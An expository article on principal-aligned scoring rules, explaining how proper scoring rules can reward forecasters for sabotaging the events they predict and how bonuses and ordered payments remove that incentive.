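# Principal-aligned scoring rules: paying forecasters without rewarding outcomes the designer dislikes

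## How forecasters are paid, and how the payment can reward sabotage

A scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster, in money or points, based on the probability they gave an event and whether it happened. Brier published the best-known scoring rule in 1950, for forecasts of the next day's weather. Scoring rules now also underlie some prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a given event happens.

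Most work on scoring rules studies whether forecasters do best by telling the truth. A different problem arises when a forecaster can also change the event. The forecaster may then earn more by making a bad outcome certain and forecasting it with full confidence than by giving an honest estimate without interfering. A principal-aligned scoring rule removes this incentive by ensuring that the forecaster's expected payment never rises when the forecaster's own actions lower the designer's expected utility. The designer is the person who sets the rule, whom economists call the principal.

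### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new product will ship on time, an example close to one in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, by Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009). The designer is the head of the company, who would like the product to ship. The forecaster is an engineer on the project, who privately believes that it will ship on time with probability p. The engineer reports a number r, which may or may not equal p, and later receives S(r, ω), where ω stands for the outcome, on time or late. Until the outcome arrives, the engineer can only weigh the two cases by their probabilities, which gives the expected payment:

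p × S(r, on time) + (1 − p) × S(r, late)

An obvious rule pays the probability that the report gave to what happened, which is r if the product ships on time and 1 − r if it is late. Neyman (2024) uses a weather forecast in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* to show that this rule rewards lying. An engineer who believes the probability of shipping on time is 0.6 expects a payment of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 1. The engineer maximizes the expected payment by reporting 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it, so the designer learns only which side of one half the belief is on.

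A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for every report. Another example is a rule that pays 0.5 if the report falls on the correct side of one half. An engineer who believes the probability is 0.6 can report 0.9 under this rule without lowering the expected payment. Wang and Yu (2026) list such rules among the proper ones in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*.

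The quadratic rule is strictly proper. In the shipping case it pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the product ships on time and 1 − r² if it is late. The engineer in effect starts with 1 and loses the squared distance between the report and the truth, with "on time" counting as 1 and "late" as 0. An engineer who believes 0.6 faces these payments:

| Report r | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Expected payment at p = 0.6 |
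|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

In general, an engineer who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a payment of 1 − p + p² − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it lowers the expected payment unless r = p. An honest report therefore has an expected payment of G(p) = 1 − p + p², called the truthful payment.

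### Why the truthful payment is convex

For the quadratic rule, G is lowest, at 0.75, when the engineer thinks the odds are even, and rises to 1 when the engineer is certain either way. G has a different curve for other proper rules, but it is always convex, meaning that a line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The mathematician Leonard Savage set out this connection between proper scoring rules and convex functions in 1971.

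On a graph with the true probability p on the horizontal axis and the expected payment on the vertical axis, each possible report has its own straight line. For a report of 0.6, the payment is 0.64 if late and 0.84 if on time. The expected payment is the average of these two numbers weighted by p, so the line runs from 0.64 at p = 0 to 0.84 at p = 1. A forecaster who believes p wants the highest line at p, and under a proper rule that is the line for the honest report. G therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines, and because the lines are straight, that edge can only bend upwards.

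The same picture explains why S(r, ·), the pair of payments attached to a report r, is a tangent to G. The line for a report of 0.6 meets the curve at p = 0.6, because there 0.6 is the honest report. It cannot rise above the curve anywhere else, because then somebody with a different belief would gain by reporting 0.6. So it touches G at that point and stays at or below it everywhere. To find the payments for any report r, draw the tangent at r and note its height at the two edges. With G′(r) for the slope of the curve,

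S(r, on time) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

S(r, late) = G(r) − r × G′(r)

At r = 0.6 the quadratic rule has G = 0.76 and a slope of 0.2, which gives back the payments of 0.84 and 0.64. Conversely, any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. The curve determines the rule except at corners, where several lines fit underneath it and the designer has to pick one. With more than two outcomes, a plane replaces the line. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, comes from a different curve, the negative of Shannon's entropy. Its penalty for calling something impossible that then happens is infinite.

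Designers have good reason to want the curvature, because it rewards forecasters for gathering information. Suppose the engineer could run a test that settles whether the product will be ready. With probability 0.6 the test comes back positive and the engineer reports 1; otherwise the engineer reports 0. Either way the payment is 1. The engineer's expected payment without the test is 0.76, so the engineer would pay up to 0.24 to run it.

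### Certainty by other means

The engineer can also earn that 0.24 by sabotaging the project. If the engineer leaves a serious fault in the build or fails to order a part, the product will certainly be late, and the engineer can report 0 and collect 1. The designer then loses the on-time launch and pays more for the forecast than an honest engineer who left the project alone would have expected to earn.

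The quadratic rule pays just as much for making success certain, since G(1) is also 1. An engineer could in principle earn that money by working every weekend until the launch. But guaranteeing a delay usually takes one person far less effort than guaranteeing success, and the payment doesn't offset that difference.

Partial sabotage pays less reliably. If the engineer cuts the chance of shipping from 0.6 to 0.5, the expected payment for a truthful forecast falls slightly, from 0.76 to 0.75. The engineer breaks even at 0.4 and profits only below that. If the chance starts at 0.4, however, any further reduction raises the expected payment. Small acts of sabotage are therefore profitable mainly on projects that are already more likely to fail than succeed, where they are probably also hardest to notice.

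Whether anyone would commit sabotage depends on the stakes. Neyman notes that multiplying a proper rule by a positive number leaves it proper, so the designer can choose the scale. If a perfect forecast earns $100, sabotage is worth $24 to the engineer, which is hardly enough to risk a job for. If a perfect forecast earns $100,000, sabotage is worth $24,000. Scaling down the payment reduces the incentive for sabotage, but also reduces the reward for careful forecasting in the same proportion.

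The engineer's other interests also matter. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and also bet on whether it will succeed. When effort itself brought a burden or a reward within a certain range, the employees worked exactly as hard as they would have without the market, and they reported truthfully. This was no longer guaranteed when effort brought neither. An ordinary salary and conscience may therefore protect a company from a badly designed rule, but the rule isn't safe without them.

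### An assumption that suited the weather

The early theory excluded sabotage by assumption. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote about paying forecasters in 1956, he expressly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Di and colleagues find the same assumption, unstated, in Brier's 1950 paper.

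This is harmless when forecasting the weather, which is what McCarthy had in mind. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the paper as a study of how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities and runs the experiments worth running. He then raised, as a further problem, the case of a business whose outcome depends on a contractor's actions. He conjectured that only selling the business to the contractor would provide full motivation, but added that he had no precise theorems to propose, even as conjectures.

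The assumption that forecasters cannot affect the outcome is still used in settings that suit it less well. Companies have run prediction markets among their own employees, who may be able to delay the projects they are betting on. The assumption also appears in current expositions. Neyman remarks that a designer may add to a proper rule any payment that depends only on the outcome, since the expert has no control over the outcome. Such a payment preserves the incentive to report honestly even when the expert does have control, because once the expert's belief is fixed, the payment has the same expected value whatever the report. But an engineer who can delay a product will care whether the extra money is paid for success or for failure.

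### The Policy Analysis Market

The worry became familiar outside economics through a small Pentagon research project. From 2001 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded work on prediction markets. One of the projects, the Policy Analysis Market, was meant to let the public trade on events in the Middle East. Hanson, an economist on the team, writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that traders were to forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement for each of eight nations.

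On 28 July 2003, US senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project. In *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), they cited examples from its website, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a missile attack from North Korea. Wyden asked why terrorists would not go online and bet, either to mislead the authorities or to raise money. The Defense Department cancelled the project the next day.

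Hanson calls the senators' charge false. He says the team never planned bets on individual terrorist attacks, the two lurid examples came from the faint background of a sample screen, and the budget limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, agrees that the organisers had not officially listed assassinations as a likely market.

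Looney also states the economic objection more precisely than the senators did, which is that someone could buy contracts on a violent act and then carry it out. Wyden had spoken mostly of terrorists profiting from attacks they already knew about, a problem of inside knowledge. In Looney's version, the prospect of profit helps to cause the attack. Looney replies that the trading limits made large profits very unlikely, and that a terrorist who wants to profit from an attack can already buy derivatives on ordinary exchanges. That seems a fair answer for this project, but it depends on the stakes being small, so it can't be used to defend a market with large ones.

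Traders do influence the events they bet on when it is profitable. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines very short-lived contracts that pay out according to an asset's price at a set moment. Shortly before that moment, holders of these contracts trade the asset to push its price to the side that pays them. They profit at the expense of other traders in the prediction market, and their trades also make the asset's price less informative.

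### Lying, influential forecasts and sabotage

The senators' complaint combined several problems that need different solutions. Hanson's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* discusses lying, manipulation and sabotage separately. With a single forecaster, it is useful to distinguish between misreporting a belief, influencing the outcome through the report, and influencing it through other actions.

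An engineer who believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 1 is misreporting. A strictly proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do this, provided that the payment is the engineer's only interest in the report. It will not help much if the engineer's boss gets angry at people who report bad news.

A report can also change the event because people read it and respond. Boeken and colleagues call such forecasts performative, and give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In their simplified version, policy makers act whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and acting always works. No forecast can then be correct, since a high one is followed by few cases and a low one by many. A forecast can also make itself come true. If the engineer's report of 0.1 persuades the company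 to abandon its launch date, the product will be late and the quadratic rule will pay 0.99, although the engineer only answered the question. Strict properness does not prevent this, because it compares reports with the probability p held fixed, and here p depends on the report. A designer can ask for a separate forecast under each possible response, which makes a correct answer possible again if the report affects the outcome only through that response. Boeken and colleagues prove that even then, classical scoring rules generally fail to elicit the correct answer without further conditions.

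Leaving a fault in the build is a different problem, because it would delay the product even if nobody read the forecast, and the forecast that follows is honest. Once the product is sure to be late, a report of 0 is both truthful and the one that pays best, as strict properness requires. The engineer's track record would not raise suspicion, because a saboteur's predictions come true, and a designer who judged forecasters by accuracy alone would think this engineer exceptionally good. Principal-aligned rules target this problem. Since the engineer already reports honestly, any fix through the payment has to come from the shape of G, which determines what each probability of shipping is worth to the person who can change it.

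## The condition a payment rule must meet

To remove the reward for sabotage, the designer must choose G so that the engineer never earns more by changing the probability in a way that makes the company worse off. Shi and colleagues (2009) defined principal-aligned mechanisms as those that meet this requirement. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the setting. The designer assigns a utility to each outcome, and the forecasters know something about the event and can influence it. Each forecaster reports only once, so none can profit by misleading the others and correcting them later.

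### The definition

Let u be the list of the designer's utilities, one for each outcome, and let p be the list of the outcomes' true probabilities. The designer's expected utility, u·p, is the sum of each utility times its probability. Suppose the forecaster can shift the probabilities from p to p′ and then report p′ honestly. The forecaster's expected payment changes from G(p) to G(p′). A proper scoring rule is principal-aligned if every such shift meets this condition:

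if u·p′ < u·p, then G(p′) ≤ G(p)

The condition is hardest to meet when the forecaster could cause any shift, because it must then hold for every pair of probability lists. If the designer can rule out some shifts, the condition has to hold for fewer pairs.

A flat fee passes the test because it pays the same whatever happens. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes principal-aligned rules as ones that incentivize beneficial actions, which slightly overstates the condition, because a rule can be aligned without encouraging such actions. The definition covers only the payment from the rule itself, so if a competitor offers the engineer a large enough bribe to delay the launch, the engineer will still profit by taking it. The designer wants to know which rules pass the test and also pay for accuracy.

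### A bonus for success

With two outcomes, the designer's expected utility rises exactly when the better outcome becomes more likely. Suppose the company wants the product to ship on time, and p is the probability that it does. Alignment then means that G never falls as p rises. The designer has to specify which outcome is better, but not how much better.

In the tangent formulas, which *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) calls the Schervish representation, the payment for success minus the payment for failure is G′(r). An aligned rule therefore has to pay at least as much for success as for failure, whatever the report, with a small exception for a report of exactly 0. The quadratic rule breaks this condition for every report below one half, where G′(r) = 2r − 1 is negative.

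Suppose the designer adds an outcome bonus of 1 whenever the product ships on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still the best policy for an engineer who cares about the average payment. Its expected value is p, which turns the truthful payment from 1 − p + p² into

G(p) = 1 + p²

This rises all the way from 1, when failure is certain, to 2, when success is.

| Report r | Payment if late | Payment if on time, no bonus | Payment if on time, with bonus | Extra pay for success, with bonus |
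|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An engineer who puts the chance of success at 0.6 now expects a payment of 1.36. Sabotage followed by a report of 0 pays 1, which is 0.36 less, whereas under the ordinary rule it raised the expected payment by 0.24. Partial sabotage also lowers the expected payment. For example, cutting the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers it from 1.16 to 1.09.

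The bonus must be at least 1 to make sabotage unprofitable for every project. With a bonus of b, an honest engineer expects 1 − (1 − b)p + p², while one who makes failure certain still gets 1. Sabotage is therefore profitable whenever p is above 0 but below 1 − b. A bonus of 0.9 protects projects with more than a 10% chance of success, but not those with a lower chance. At a 5% chance, for example, the honest engineer expects 0.9975 and the saboteur gets 1.

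The same calculation works for other proper rules with two outcomes. Because G is convex, its slope is lowest at p = 0, so the designer can check the slope there and, if it is negative, add a bonus of the same size. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar device for tasks with a completion time, setting an outcome-only payment by bounding the slope of G.

The bonus doesn't change the reward for gathering information, because it adds a straight line to G and so leaves the curvature the same. An engineer who runs a test that settles the question expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, which is still 0.24 more than the 1.36 expected from an honest forecast of 0.6 without the test. The bonus does raise the designer's expected payment for that forecast from 0.76 to 1.36. If the budget caps any single payment at 1, the designer has to halve every payment, and the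 test is then worth only 0.12 to the engineer. A fine of 1 for failure would create the same incentives as the bonus and cost the designer 1 less, but an engineer who confidently predicted success and was wrong would then owe the company money.

These figures assume that the engineer cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the link between proper rules and convex functions depends on this assumption, and reports earlier work showing that risk-averse forecasters shift their reports towards even odds. Under the plain quadratic rule, the safe report is 0.5, which pays 0.75 whatever happens. The bonus moves the safe report to 0, which pays 1 whatever happens, so a risk-averse engineer is tempted to understate the chance of success. If the engineer values money by its square root and believes 0.6, the best report is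 about 0.58 under the plain rule and about 0.50 with the bonus.

The protection against sabotage is more robust because it holds whatever the engineer's attitude to risk. Success pays at least as much as failure for every report, so nobody who prefers more money to less can gain by making failure more likely. A designer who knows the engineer's utility for money can also restore the incentive to report honestly by paying the amount whose utility equals the score.

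### Why the logarithmic rule resists repair

Under the logarithmic rule, the payment for success minus the payment for failure is ln r − ln(1 − r). This difference is about −4.6 for a report of 1% and −6.9 for a report of 0.1%, and it falls without limit as the report approaches 0. Whatever bonus the designer adds for success, failure still pays more if the report is low enough. With a bonus of 5, an engineer who thinks the project has a 0.5% chance of success expects slightly less than 0 from an honest forecast, but could get exactly 0 by making failure certain and reporting 0.

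So no finite bonus makes this rule aligned, but the incentive for sabotage shrinks very fast as the bonus grows. The most that anyone can gain from sabotage under a bonus of b is ln(1 + e^−b), which is 0.69 without a bonus, 0.0067 with a bonus of 5 and 0.000045 with a bonus of 10. A designer who thinks sabotage always takes some effort may find that acceptable, although the definition of alignment doesn't take that effort into account.

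Alternatively, the designer can refuse extreme reports. If reports must fall between 1% and 99%, a bonus of 4.6 is enough. Widening the range to between 0.1% and 99.9% raises the required bonus to 6.9. Alignment needs only the lower limit, while the upper one caps the penalty when a launch that looked almost certain to succeed fails. The drawback of limiting reports is that an engineer who thinks the chance of success is one in a million can't report that.

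This flaw matters because the logarithmic rule is so common. Chen and Pennock described the market maker built on it as the de facto standard for prediction markets, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the training loss of large language models is the same rule with its sign reversed. The usual definition allows a bonus for each outcome, which Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, writes as an arbitrary constant. The rule rewards honest reporting whatever the constants are, but no choice of constants makes it aligned.

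### More than two outcomes

Suppose a product could ship complete, ship with features missing, or not ship at all, and the designer's utilities for these outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0. One project is certain to ship with features missing, so its probabilities are (0, 1, 0). Another is equally likely to ship complete or not at all, so its probabilities are (0.5, 0, 0.5). Both have an expected utility of 0.5.

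If the engineer could bring about any shift, an aligned rule would have to pay the same expected amount for honest forecasts of these two projects. But under a common version of the quadratic rule for several outcomes, the expected payment for an honest forecast is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for the certain project and 0.5 for the gamble. If the gamble improves slightly, to (0.51, 0, 0.49), the designer prefers it to the certain project, but its expected payment is still only about 0.5. The engineer could almost double that payment by making sure that features are missing.

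Any two probability lists p and q with the same expected utility must have the same G, unless that utility is already the highest possible. If it isn't, mixing a small share t of the designer's best outcome into p gives a list that is better for the designer than q, so alignment requires G(q) to be no higher than G at the mixture. Because G is convex, G at the mixture is at most (1 − t) × G(p) + t × G(best), where G(best) is the truthful payment when the best outcome is certain. This bound approaches G(p) as t shrinks to zero, so G(q) can't exceed G(p). Swapping p and q gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal. G therefore depends on the probabilities only through the designer's expected utility, except possibly when several outcomes tie for best and all the probability is on them.

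Bonuses can't fix this. The designer could pay 0.5 extra for a complete product and 0.5 extra for no product, which brings the truthful payment for both projects to 1. But a project halfway between them, at (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), also has an expected utility of 0.5, and its truthful payment would be only 0.625. A strictly convex G is always lower between two points of equal height than at those points, and bonuses don't change its curvature. So no strictly proper rule is aligned when there are three or more outcomes and no limits on the engineer's actions. The problem doesn't arise with two outcomes because each expected utility then corresponds to only one probability.

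The payments follow from the tangent picture, with a plane touching G from below at r in place of the line. Starting from r, change the probabilities in a way that leaves the designer's expected utility the same. G stays level, so the plane can't rise in that direction or in the opposite one, and must be level too. The payment can therefore vary between outcomes only in proportion to their utilities:

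S(r, ω) = a(r) × u(ω) + b(r), with a(r) ≥ 0

The number a(r) can't be negative because G never falls as expected utility rises. In effect, the forecaster receives a fixed sum b(r) and a stake a(r) in the designer's utility, both determined by the report. The designer has extra freedom only when a report assigns some outcome zero probability, and then only in choosing what to pay if that outcome happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same form in *Decision Scoring Rules*, where an expert recommends a decision.

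Conversely, every proper rule of this form is aligned. Suppose the engineer shifts the probabilities from p to p′ and this makes the designer worse off. Because the payment rises with the designer's utility, reporting p′ without making the shift would have earned the engineer at least as much as reporting p′ after it. Since the rule is proper, honestly reporting p would have earned at least as much as that false report, so the engineer gains nothing from the shift.

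Under one such rule, the engineer reports a single number m, the designer's expected utility, and receives 1 + 2m × u(ω) − m². With two outcomes, this is the quadratic rule plus the bonus of 1. If the true expected utility is M, the engineer's expected payment is 1 + M² − (m − M)², which only the honest report m = M maximizes. The honest report is 0.5 for both of the projects above. The engineer then receives 1.75 for a complete product, 1.25 for one with features missing and 0.75 for none, so the expected payment is 1.25 for either project.

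The rule thus rewards an accurate estimate of expected utility, but it can't reward a forecaster for distinguishing a certain disappointment from an even gamble. Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove a general version of this trade-off in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. If a rule requires only a summary of the forecaster's belief, the corresponding convex function must be flat across all beliefs for which the same summary is the best report.

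The difference between the two projects could matter to a sales department. The designer can still ask the engineer for all three probabilities, and an engineer with no other interest in the matter has no reason to lie. But the rule doesn't pay the engineer to find out which project the company has, so a test that reveals this is worth nothing to the engineer. A test that reveals how the gamble will turn out is worth 0.25, because it changes the expected utility to either 1 or 0.

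Risk aversion is also a bigger problem here than with two outcomes. An engineer whose utility is the square root of money prefers the certain middle outcome to the gamble (0.51, 0, 0.49), even with the best report for each. The gamble is slightly better for the company, but the rule gives this engineer an incentive to choose the middle outcome because its payment is safer.

### Acting after the report

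The condition on G describes a forecaster who acts before reporting. Boutilier, like Oesterheld and colleagues, describes the experts in Shi and colleagues' model as acting after they report. The order makes no difference for an engineer who plans ahead, because one who intends to sabotage the project can report 0, do the damage later and collect the same G(0).

The order does matter if the engineer reports honestly and only later gets the idea of sabotage, or the opportunity for it. The two possible payments are then fixed, and the engineer cares only about which is larger. Under the quadratic rule without a bonus, success pays 0.20 more than failure after a report of 0.6, so the engineer prefers success. After a report of 0.4, failure pays 0.20 more, and sabotage raises the expected payment from 0.76 to 0.84. Planning the sabotage before reporting would have raised it to 1. Sabotage after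 an honest report never gains more than planned sabotage, because an engineer who plans ahead can match the report to the outcome.

A rule of the form a(r) × u(ω) + b(r), with a(r) never negative, prevents both. Whatever the engineer has reported, a later action that lowers the designer's expected utility can't raise the expected payment.

The exception is again a report that calls an outcome impossible. Suppose a rule pays a flat fee of 1 but fines anyone 10 who reports 0 and then sees the product ship on time. Honest engineers never expect to pay the fine, so G is 1 everywhere and the rule meets the condition. But if an engineer honestly reports 0 and then finds a spare part that would save the launch, using it would cost the engineer 10, so the engineer has a reason not to use it. Dropping the fine removes this incentive without changing G, and the designer loses nothing.

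### Choosing the direction

An aligned rule still pays the engineer to influence the outcome. With the bonus, raising the chance of success from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.64 to the engineer's expected payment, compared with 0.24 under the plain quadratic rule. Every strictly proper rule creates some incentive of this kind, because its G is strictly convex and so can't be constant. A forecaster who can move the probabilities from a point where G is lower to one where it is higher will gain by doing so. Only a rule with a constant G, which amounts to a flat fee, rewards no shift at all.

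The reward for information leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a test would move the engineer's belief from p to one of two new values. The test is worth paying for only if G is higher on average at those values than at p. G must then exceed G(p) by at least that average gain at one of the two values, and an engineer who could bring about that probability directly would earn at least as much as from running the test. In the shipping example, the test is worth 0.24 with or without the bonus. Under the plain rule, making success certain and making failure certain are also worth 0.24 each. With the bonus, making success certain gains 0.64 and making failure certain loses 0.36. Weighted by the chances of 0.6 and 0.4, these average 0.24.

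The designer can therefore choose the direction of the incentive. Under the plain quadratic rule, the expected payment is lowest at even odds, so a forecaster there can profit by making success either more or less likely. The bonus moves the lowest point to certain failure, where any change in the odds is an improvement for the company.

The choice also matters when publishing a forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will have a run, while depositors read the forecast and respond. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would be accurate once published. They show that with two outcomes, a forecaster choosing among accurate forecasts will prefer the highest or the lowest. The quadratic rule pays 0.91 on average for both extremes, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less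 likely. A bonus of 1 for no run raises the expected payment to 1.81 at 10% but only to 1.01 at 90%.

But the bonus also increases the incentive to publish an inaccurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error in the best-paid report is at most the strength of the report's effect on the outcome, multiplied by the slope of G and divided by its curvature. With two outcomes, the error equals this bound whenever the best-paid report lies strictly between 0 and 1. The bonus increases the slope without changing the curvature. Suppose a confident forecast encourages the engineer's colleagues, so that each extra 10 percentage points in the report raises the true chance of shipping on time by 1 point. If the engineer's best-paid report is 60%, the true chance is 59% under the plain quadratic rule, but only 54% with the bonus.

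## Limiting what the forecaster can do, and allowing for uncertain preferences

With three or more outcomes, an aligned rule can't pay for the full list of probabilities if the engineer could shift them in any way they liked. Few employees have that much control. Shi and colleagues report a richer set of aligned rules both when the forecaster's actions are restricted and when designers are unsure of their own utilities. Either approach can make the full probabilities worth paying for, but if its assumptions are wrong, some harmful actions will be profitable.

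### An engineer who can only do damage

Suppose the product can again ship complete, ship with features missing, or not ship at all, and the engineer can break things but can't fix them. Every allowed shift then moves probability from better outcomes to worse ones. A shift does this exactly when it raises neither the chance of a complete product nor the chance that anything ships. Going from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) meets this condition, but going to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) doesn't, because the chance that something ships rises from 0.7 to 0.8. When a shift meets the condition, economists say that the original probabilities first-order stochastically dominate the new ones.

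For an engineer limited to these downward shifts, a proper rule is aligned if a better outcome never pays less than a worse one, whatever the report. Payments with this property are ordered. Write S(r, p) for the expected payment from reporting r when the true probabilities are p. If the engineer does damage that takes the probabilities from p to p′, then

G(p′) = S(p′, p′) ≤ S(p′, p) ≤ G(p)

The argument is the same as for unrestricted shifts, except that the first inequality now follows from the order, because undoing the damage moves probability back to outcomes that pay at least as much. The second inequality holds because the rule is proper.

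The order is also almost necessary. If a report assigns a better outcome some probability, the engineer could shift a little of that probability to a worse one. If the worse outcome paid more, the plane that touches G at that report would rise along the shift, and G would rise too because it never lies below the plane. Only payments for outcomes to which the report assigns zero probability can break the order.

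The designer only has to supply a ranking, so a company that values the product with missing features at 0.1 and one that values it at 0.9 can use the same rule. Restricting the forecaster's possible beliefs would not give the designer similar freedom in choosing a proper rule. Frongillo and Kash show that a rule that is proper for a limited set of beliefs can always be extended to one that is proper for every mixture of them.

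Economists who study pay for output use the same condition. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) calls such contracts monotone, says they prevent an agent from withholding or sabotaging output, and credits the observation to a 1990 paper by Innes. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (Lauzier, 2021) shows how the condition arises in a small example. An entrepreneur's pay depends on whether profit is low, medium or high. If medium profit pays less than low profit, an entrepreneur with a medium profit will burn money until the profit looks low. The financier can raise the pay for medium profit to match the pay for low profit. The entrepreneur then receives the same amount as before in every case and no longer burns money.

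Ordering the payments therefore adds no cost in that example, where the entrepreneur can burn money, but it can be expensive when the agent can't. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives an example in which an employer can secure the most useful action for an expected payment of 2.04, but only by paying 3.93 for one outcome and less for the two above it. An expected payment of 2.04 is not enough to secure that action if the payments must be ordered.

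### Bonuses for three outcomes

A designer can build an ordered rule from the quadratic rule for several outcomes, which pays 2r(ω) − |r|², where r(ω) is the probability the report gave to the actual outcome and |r|² is the sum of the squared reported probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the Brier score as the same formula minus 1. The payment ranges from −1, if the engineer was certain of a wrong outcome, to 1, if the engineer was certain of the right one. These payments aren't ordered, because an engineer who reports with certainty that nothing will ship gets 1 if nothing ships and −1 if the product ships complete.

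Now add a bonus of 4 for a complete product, 2 for one with features missing and 0 for none:

| Report (complete, missing, none) | Payment if none | Payment if missing | Payment if complete | Expected payment if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.02 | 2.22 | 4.62 | 2.98 |

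The payments are ordered because the quadratic part always lies between −1 and 1. The engineer gets at most 1 if there is no product, between 1 and 3 if the product has missing features, and at least 3 if it is complete. The steps between the bonuses can't be smaller, because an engineer who is certain that features will be missing gets 3 whether the product has missing features or is complete. With a smaller bonus for completeness, this engineer would get less for a complete product than for an incomplete one.

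The rule also remains strictly proper. When the true probabilities are p, an engineer who reports r expects

|p|² + 4p(complete) + 2p(missing) − |r − p|²

As with two outcomes, only the last term depends on the report, and an honest report makes it zero. The engineer now has a reason to find out all three probabilities. Suppose a project is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type will certainly ship with features missing. The second has even odds of shipping complete or not shipping at all. A test that tells the engineer which type the project is would be worth 0.375 under this rule, but nothing under the aligned rules for unrestricted shifts.

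With the bonuses, payments span 6 units instead of 2. If every payment must lie between 0 and 1, the designer has to scale the payments down, and the reward for accuracy falls to a third of what the plain quadratic rule could offer within the same limits. With ten ranked outcomes and bonuses that rise in equal steps of 2, it falls to a tenth.

Splitting the forecast into yes-or-no questions uses the budget differently. Gneiting and Raftery describe the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores for every threshold that a numerical outcome might exceed. Here the designer can ask whether anything will ship and whether it will ship complete, and score each answer using the two-outcome quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 for yes. The two answers determine all three probabilities, so the sum of their scores is strictly proper. The payments span only 4 units, and they are ordered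 because yes never pays less than no.

Which version is better depends on what the designer wants to know. With payments between 0 and 1, a test that reveals the outcome of an even gamble between a complete product and none is worth 0.125 under the two questions and 0.083 under the three bonuses. The test that distinguishes the certain disappointment from the gamble is worth 0.031 under the two questions and 0.0625 under the three bonuses.

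### An engineer who can choose the risk

Suppose the engineer is not limited to downward shifts. The company's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the engineer is attempting an ambitious design that is equally likely to work completely or leave nothing to ship. The engineer could drop the ambitious part, which would change the probabilities from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0.98, 0.02). The company's expected utility would fall from 0.50 to 0.49, while the engineer's expected payment would rise from 2.50 to about 2.92.

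The payment rises because the new forecast is much more certain, which raises the quadratic part from 0.50 to 0.96, while the expected bonus falls only from 2 to 1.96. Ordered payments don't prevent this shift because it isn't downward. It removes any chance of a complete product but raises the chance that something ships from 0.5 to 0.98. Most people wouldn't call it sabotage, since project managers often cut scope and this one could give a respectable reason for doing so.

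The company loses little in this case, and its possible loss is limited. These bonuses are four times the company's utilities, so the engineer's truthful payment is |p|² plus four times the expected utility. With three outcomes, |p|² is between 1/3 and 1, so greater certainty can add at most 2/3 to the payment. A shift that lowers expected utility by more than 1/6 therefore can't be profitable for the engineer. Making the bonuses ten times as large reduces that limit to 1/60. But deterring the shift above would take a bonus of about 46 for a complete product and half that for one with features missing, and the reward for accuracy would then be a very small part of the payment.

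Boeken and colleagues use a similar idea for forecasts that determine which action somebody takes. If the designer knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least Δ, the designer can pay the forecaster according to utility and add a strictly proper score too small to outweigh Δ. For the engineer, this would allow the rule with bonuses of 4, 2 and 0 even if any kind of shift were possible, provided that every harmful shift lost the company at least 1/6. It is hard to be sure of that, because somebody who can cause a large loss can usually cause a smaller one too.

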